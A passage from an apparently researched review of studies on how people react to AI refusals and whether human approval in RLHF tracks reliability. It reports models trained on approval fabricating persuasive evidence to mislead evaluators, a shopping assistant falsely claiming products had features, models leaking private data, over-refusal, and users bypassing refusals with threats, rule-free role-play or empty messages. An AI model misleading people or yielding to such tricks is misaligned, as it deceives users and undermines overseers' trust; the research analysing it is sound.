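| Flagged | 796 | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Flagged as illicit | 443 | 15% | 34% | 51% |

Refusals did somewhat better on flagged prompts, which suggests that users are more forgiving when the reason for refusing is obvious. But some of the improvement could also arise because the competing model is more likely to refuse flagged prompts too, and a refusal is unlikely to do much worse than another refusal. The higher share of ties is consistent with this, and Pasch did not adjust the figures for the competing model's refusals.

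Even on prompts flagged as illicit, users preferred the other response to the refusal 69% of the time, leaving out ties. In the earlier calculation for RLHF, a preference of about that size was enough to make refusals rare, so a developer who trained a model on such votes alone would risk removing refusals that its own policy requires.

The votes are a large sample of real choices, but Chatbot Arena's users chose to test chatbots and may be unusually keen to see what a model will agree to. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The votes also don't include reasons, so a user who thought a refusal was appropriate but dull looks the same in the data as one who found it insulting.

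### Leaving the conversation after a refusal

*Refusal Aversion in the Wild* (*RAW*; Kireyev, 2026) measured whether people sent another message after a refusal. Ratings and votes don't show what people do next.

Users of Koala-13b, a small open model from 2023, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue a conversation after a refusal than after other responses. Part of this gap comes from the prompts rather than the refusals, because models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever response they get.

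Kireyev's solution relies on the fact that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt one time and answer it another. In the logs of one version of GPT-4 Turbo, ten conversations open with the same request for a cartoon episode in which a girl hypnotises her cousin to act like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Chance largely determined which conversation got the answer, much as it would in a randomised experiment.

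The method works as follows:

1. Kireyev takes conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and keeps those whose first prompt has at least a slight risk according to OpenAI's moderation tool.
2. A language model labels each first response as a refusal or not. The outcome is whether the user then sends another message.
3. Another model turns each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings have similar lists.
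4. From the conversations in which the model answered, a statistical model learns to predict how likely a user is to continue after an answer to a given prompt. It makes this prediction for each refused prompt.
5. The estimate is the average difference between what users did after a refusal and what the prediction says they would have done after an answer. A correction for errors in the predictions gives extra weight to answered prompts that resemble the refused ones.

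In symbols, the quantity is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\big]$$

Here $T = 1$ means that the model refused. $Y(1)$ is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and $Y(0)$ is defined the same way for an answer. In one of the nine refused cartoon conversations, the user left, so $Y(1)$ was 0. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29%, so this conversation is counted in the average as $0 - 0.29 = -0.29$.

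Kireyev applied the method to 15 models, four of them in two samples, and got 13 reasonably precise estimates. The risky samples contain only prompts with some moderation risk. The general samples come from ordinary traffic, and Kireyev then selected the risky prompts from them.

| Model and sample | Change in users continuing, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version (risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
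| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o (risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini (risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to 1.8 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini (general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to 0.4 |
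| GPT-4.1 mini (risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| Llama-13b, with pretraining only | 0.3 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (risky) | 8.2 | −5.9 to 22.2 |

Seven estimates show a clear drop, of 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but for different reasons. For GPT-4.1 mini, the interval excludes a drop of one point or more. For GPT-4o mini in the risky sample, the interval includes both no drop and a drop of 11 points. Koala-13b's gap shrank from 21 points to 3 after the adjustment, so most of the gap came from the prompts rather than the refusals.

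The estimates for the three versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo fall from 17.4 to 9.8 points over ten months, but the intervals overlap too much to show that OpenAI had learned to refuse more gracefully. Kireyev also cites the two results for GPT-4o as evidence that how much users penalize a refusal depends on who they are. This is plausible, although the 4.7-point difference between the two results is not quite statistically significant if the samples are independent.

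### Users who stay to try again

Continuing the conversation is a poor sign of satisfaction. Kireyev used a language model to classify the messages that users sent after a refusal. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request. In another 20%, users tried to get around the chatbot's safety training, for instance by threatening the chatbot or asking it to play a character without rules. Users did this in only 6.5% of messages sent after an answer.

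In the sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the extreme case, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model respond again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused. Kireyev attributes the positive estimate for this model to such persistent users. The estimate fell from 8.2 points to 1.9 when the comparison was limited to pairs of different users.

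Leaving is also ambiguous, because the user may be irritated or may have accepted that the model won't help and moved on to something else. Since much of the continued chat was users pressing the model to give in, Kireyev argues that refusals reduce satisfied use by at least as much as the estimates suggest. That may be right, but the logs don't record who was satisfied.

### Limits of the log method

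The method assumes that no hidden difference between prompts affects both the model's choice to refuse and the user's choice to leave. Kireyev tested how strong such a difference would need to be to overturn the results. For six of the 13 estimates, it would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts, but a weaker difference could overturn the other seven. Relabelling the refusals with a different language model left the larger effects intact but made the effect for Vicuna-13b statistically insignificant.

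A more basic limit is that the method can only measure refusals to prompts that a model sometimes answers. If a model always refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, the logs contain no answered version to compare with. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts in its sample, which left too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. The results therefore apply more to borderline requests than to the clearest cases for refusing. Kireyev also did not separate justified refusals from false ones, or safety refusals from refusals for lack of ability.

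The logs run from 2023 to mid-2025, so they include none of the current leading models and mostly predate safe completions. Both collections come from free research websites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev used only conversations in English. Kireyev also measured only whether the user sent another message, so the estimates don't show whether users who left after a refusal came back later.

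Ratings, votes and chat logs, though gathered by quite different methods, all suggest that people mind curt refusals most. In the logs, short refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo reduced the share of users who continued by 16.6 percentage points, while long ones reduced it by 9.6. The model may have written its longer refusals in response to different kinds of prompts, which could explain some of this difference.

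### What dislike of a refusal says about trust

Of the ten questions Zheng and colleagues asked, the one about willingness to use the chatbot again comes closer to measuring trust than any other measure here. But participants were stating an intention about a fictional chatbot they had just met. A vote on Chatbot Arena compares two responses to one prompt, and a user can prefer the less trustworthy model because it did what they wanted. Sending another message is real behaviour, but it shows reliance only if the user acts on what the model told them, and a user who rephrases a refused request is rejecting the model's answer.

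Even if ratings did measure trust, a lower rating after a safety refusal might not be a mistake. When a model refuses to write a phishing email, the fraudster who asked for it should expect less help from the model in future, and so is right to trust it less in Lee and See's sense. The intended recipients have good reason to trust the model more, but nobody asks them to rate it. Nahar and colleagues found that people also dislike abstentions, but an abstention usually protects the person who dislikes it.

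A user's vote against a refusal is very weak evidence about whether the model should have refused. Pasch's figures allow a rough test, with the moderation tool's flags as an imperfect stand-in for justification. The tool did not flag the prompts behind 70% of all ethical refusals and 75% of the ethical refusals that lost their comparison. The gap would be larger if people disliked unjustified refusals much more than justified ones.

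User reactions become informative once someone has settled by other means whether the model should have refused. If a request for a joke was harmless, the refusal irritated the user for no benefit, and frequent irritation of this kind is a good reason to retrain the model. If the request was dangerous, ratings can help developers choose between two equally safe refusals. This choice matters because people who find a careful model insufferable can switch to a careless one. But developers would still have to check that the preferred refusal is candid, since the one that Zheng and colleagues' participants liked best never disclosed that the model was withholding anything.

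## Tests of whether human approval tracks reliability

Researchers can test whether approval tracks reliability by asking people to judge answers to questions that have an answer key. The best-known test of this kind, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), found that people approved of a model's answers more often after RLHF, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how each phase of training changed scores on trust-related benchmarks. Both studies used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards. Neither trained a model to refuse, so they bear on refusals only indirectly, by showing what can happen when training rewards whatever people prefer.

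### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. For the reading task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, picking one of two answers and arguing for it. For the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, then applied PPO with one of three rewards:

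- for reading, a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments;
- also for reading, a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena;
- for programming, a rule that rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests.

The programming rule stood in for human feedback. In a pilot, evaluators mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

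After training, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students judged the programs, without knowing which version produced them. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

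| Measure | Reading, reward from verdicts | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The increases in the false positive rate that the paper highlights, 24% for reading and 18% for programming, are in percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

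After the model was trained with the first reward, evaluators choosing between two possible answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. In three minutes they could read perhaps a fifth of such a passage, so they must have relied heavily on the model's argument. This makes the test hard but not unrealistic, since paid annotators are often in a hurry too.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF than on earlier ones (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the reward. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on correctness itself, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

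### How the mistakes became more convincing

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the RLHF version did so more convincingly. On a question about open-access journals, the earlier version offered only general reasoning, while the RLHF version gave precise economic statistics, which an evaluator wrote showed the answer was right. The earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The RLHF version defended the same answer throughout, picked passages that seemed to support it, and made subtler logical errors.

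The trained model's programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed. One incorrect program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but had an error that was easier to find.

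### A model that could not have known the answer

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of its usual length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. Even before RLHF, the model that Wen and colleagues released chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

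The model should have abstained on most of these questions, but the task didn't allow it. The reading results therefore show what RLHF can do when a model can't determine the answer, can't abstain, and is rewarded for sounding right. This finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests, but it covers the situation that training models to abstain is supposed to prevent.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. They switched to Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

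They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing information, but one of their runs complicates this. When they used Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but put the information problems back, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, whereas it did fall when they reran the original setup. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the change of model or prompt must also have made a difference.

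They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the remaining mistakes might still be more convincing than those made before RLHF. Even so, people would probably be misled less often. If evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, as they did in the original experiment with this reward, they would accept a wrong answer on about 35% of questions when the model was right half the time, and on about 20% when it was right 72% of the time. Before RLHF, the figure was about 22%.

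The programming result has held up better, though nobody has repeated it. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues write in another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

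That version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that many companies also shorten long texts during training, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates annotators who have no time to check it. The second argument is somewhat convincing, but the human evaluators did have the passage, and the original paper mentions neither restriction. A developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it has no way to answer.

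### A shopping assistant that stopped admitting ignorance

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem in a setting where the model had the available facts and could say that it didn't know. (A different team developed Abstain-R1.) They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B as shopping assistants, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant's product information showed that the cheapest item had it, showed that the item lacked it, or didn't settle the question. Another language model classified the assistant's claims. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

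| Product information | Assistant claimed the item had the feature | Assistant expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% to 97.8% | 8.8% to 1.0% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% to 84.5% | 62.3% to 9.7% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% to 67.9% | 26.3% to 6.3% |

After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, up sharply from before. But when the feature was unknown, the assistant's ratio of admissions of ignorance to positive claims fell from about 3:1 to 1:9. In the idealised calculation for RLHF with $\beta = 0.2$, a 66% preference for the positive claim would be enough to cause a shift this large.

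The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge after RLHF. Liang, Hu and colleagues estimated its belief in each claim from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. Their "Bullshit Index" is $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the correlation between these beliefs and what the model claimed. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285.

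Misleading is especially tempting in a shop, because customers are happiest to hear that the cheapest item has everything. On a broader set of 2,400 advisory scenarios, four kinds of misleading language increased by only 8% to 10%. One kind was vague hedging, such as "may help in some cases", so a model can sound more tentative after RLHF while admitting ignorance less often.

### Whether people learn which model to trust

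People can learn to discount an unreliable model if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five difficult questions with an assistant in separate conversations. For the first four, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the always-right assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

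People in an earlier test answered only 47% of the questions correctly, with two options to choose from, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against, like someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. The assistants never declined to answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to value a model that abstained at the right times. They would probably need feedback for that too, including on what the model would have said if it had answered.

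Explanations may not be a good substitute for feedback. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged whether an AI's answers to difficult science and maths problems were right. Half of the answers were wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, while arguments for and against an answer help people tell whether it is correct.

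Their numbers support this only weakly. Judging by the published accuracy figures, people accepted about 53% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58% when they saw one defending the answer, and 47% when they saw arguments on both sides. Each group had only 25 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so these differences could be due to chance. The increase was clearer for correct answers, which people accepted 61% of the time with no explanation and 75% with the one-sided explanation.

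### Which phase changed the benchmark scores

Wen and colleagues compared models only before and after reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also tested theirs before SFT, so they could tell which phase caused a change. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. The percentage changes below appear to be relative to each starting score.

| Benchmark | Change over the whole process | Phase that contributed most |
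|---|---|---|
| Moral wrongs the model missed | From 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO or 40.3% with DPO | SFT helped, then PPO and DPO helped further |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | SFT |
| Truthfulness | Down 25% | SFT |
| Privacy leakage | Up 12% | PPO and DPO |
| Toxic language | No clear change | None |

Human preferences may still have contributed to the worse results on stereotypes and truthfulness, even though SFT played a larger role in them than PPO or DPO. In this study, SFT trained the model to imitate the preferred response from each pair, so annotators' choices had already shaped the model before either PPO or DPO began.

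The ethics and stereotype scores may both partly reflect a tendency to answer yes. In the ethics test, the model is given 983 descriptions of wrong actions and has to judge whether each goes against human morality, so the right answer is always yes. In the stereotype test, it has to state whether it agrees with prejudiced statements, so the right answer is always no. A model that answered yes more often would therefore look both more ethical and more prejudiced. Li and colleagues suggest that the preference data made the models more inclined to agree with users. A refusal test has the same problem if it includes only questions that should be refused, because a model that refused more often would score better even if it couldn't tell which questions to refuse.

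The privacy test comes closest to measuring refusals. A user gives the model a piece of personal information, stresses that it is private, and then asks the model to reveal it. The model should decline, but PPO and DPO made it comply more often. Li and colleagues suspect that it learned to comply from comparisons that rewarded helpfulness.

Li and colleagues expected larger models to show similar trends but did not test any. In other work, InstructGPT's score on the same truthfulness benchmark roughly doubled during RLHF, but Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that RLHF raised a newer Llama model's error rate when the model had no documents to consult. The effect on truthfulness evidently depends on the preference data and the test, so the 25% fall and its attribution to SFT may not hold for current models.

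### Raters who contradict themselves

Even a well-designed comparison depends on meaningful ratings. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two responses and then explain why. In 200 cases, when asked to explain, they were shown the response they had rejected and told they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected response instead, they praised it as specific and accurate, although it wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet.

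Someone who fails to notice a swap might well make the same original choice again, so the failure doesn't prove that the choice was arbitrary. More worryingly, participants agreed with the labels in Anthropic's preference data only 56.1% of the time, when random guessing would give 50%.

Random errors in the labels mostly weaken the effect of RLHF. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels flips at random, a true preference $P$ appears in the data as $\epsilon + (1 - 2\epsilon)P$. With 10% of labels flipped, a 70% preference for guessing appears as 66%. In the idealised calculation at $\beta = 0.2$, training on the 66% preference lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 25%, compared with 12% if the labels were accurate.

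A developer might not notice such errors. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, its accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Flipping 30% of the labels did much more damage when the pairs were close calls than when one response was obviously better. Two refusals of the same request are often a close call, so labels comparing them may be the least stable and the easiest to corrupt.

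Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. For prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the paired harm ratings differed by more than 15 points, although this figure covers only three pairs of prompts.

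The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

Removing inconsistent annotators could change which safety refusals count as justified. Suppose a model refuses 100 prompts and the full panel considers 70 of them harmful, so the other 30 are false refusals. If removing the inconsistent annotators changed 18 of those 30 verdicts to harmful, only 12 false refusals would remain. The model would look much more reliable even though it hadn't changed. In training, the inconsistent ratings could teach a reward model to favour answering prompts that the more consistent annotators would want refused.

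The consistent annotators aren't necessarily right. Someone who rates every prompt 100, the highest possible harm rating, is perfectly consistent, so some of the apparent consistency may be indiscriminate strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether removing or downweighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. A study of refusals could at least measure how inconsistent its raters are by showing them a few of the same refusals twice.

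### Answers mistaken for refusals

Large studies usually use a program or a language model to identify refusals, and either can mislabel responses. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about social values in the Middle East and North Africa, and used a small language model to label refusals. Three people then reviewed 500 of the responses labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer.

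Many of these responses began like refusals. A model might output a disclaimer that it had no specific data and then estimate the answer as 3 on the survey's scale, or decline to give a personal opinion and then give the requested number as an illustration. The reviewers agreed with one another almost perfectly, so the cases were not especially hard for people to judge.

The overall error rate may be higher than the rate in the reviewed sample. Among all 218,901 responses labelled as refusals, a rule-based check flagged 36.5% as probable answers, compared with 27.6% in the reviewed sample. If the sample was random, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

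Mistakes like these can make a model seem more cautious than it is. FANAR-1.9B, a small Arabic model that tends to ramble and hedge, appeared to refuse sensitive questions 20.5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, but the difference fell to 1.9 points after correction. RLHF can also make models hedge more, so a judge that mistakes hedging for refusal could report more refusals after RLHF even if the model answered just as often. For example, if 27.2% of RUL's reported refusals were really answers, its refusal rate would fall from 92% to 67%, slightly below the baseline's reported rate. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be easy to check.

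Mislabelled answers could also inflate the ratings for refusals. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, satisfaction averaged 1.23 for refusals without a reason and about 3.4 for answers. If 27.2% of the responses labelled as refusals were actually answers with that average rating, the whole group would average 1.81. Genuine refusals that gave a reason averaged 1.91, which is close enough that a researcher could credit RLHF with better refusals when it had only produced more hedged answers.

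A judge can also make the opposite mistake and recognise only blunt refusals. It then leaves out the considerate ones, which people are likely to rate more highly, so refusals as a whole look less popular than they are. Zahraei and colleagues' check can't show how often this happens, because their reviewers saw only responses already labelled as refusals. Zahraei and colleagues recommend that future work grade responses on a scale from refusing to answering, because many of the disputed responses partly refused and partly answered.
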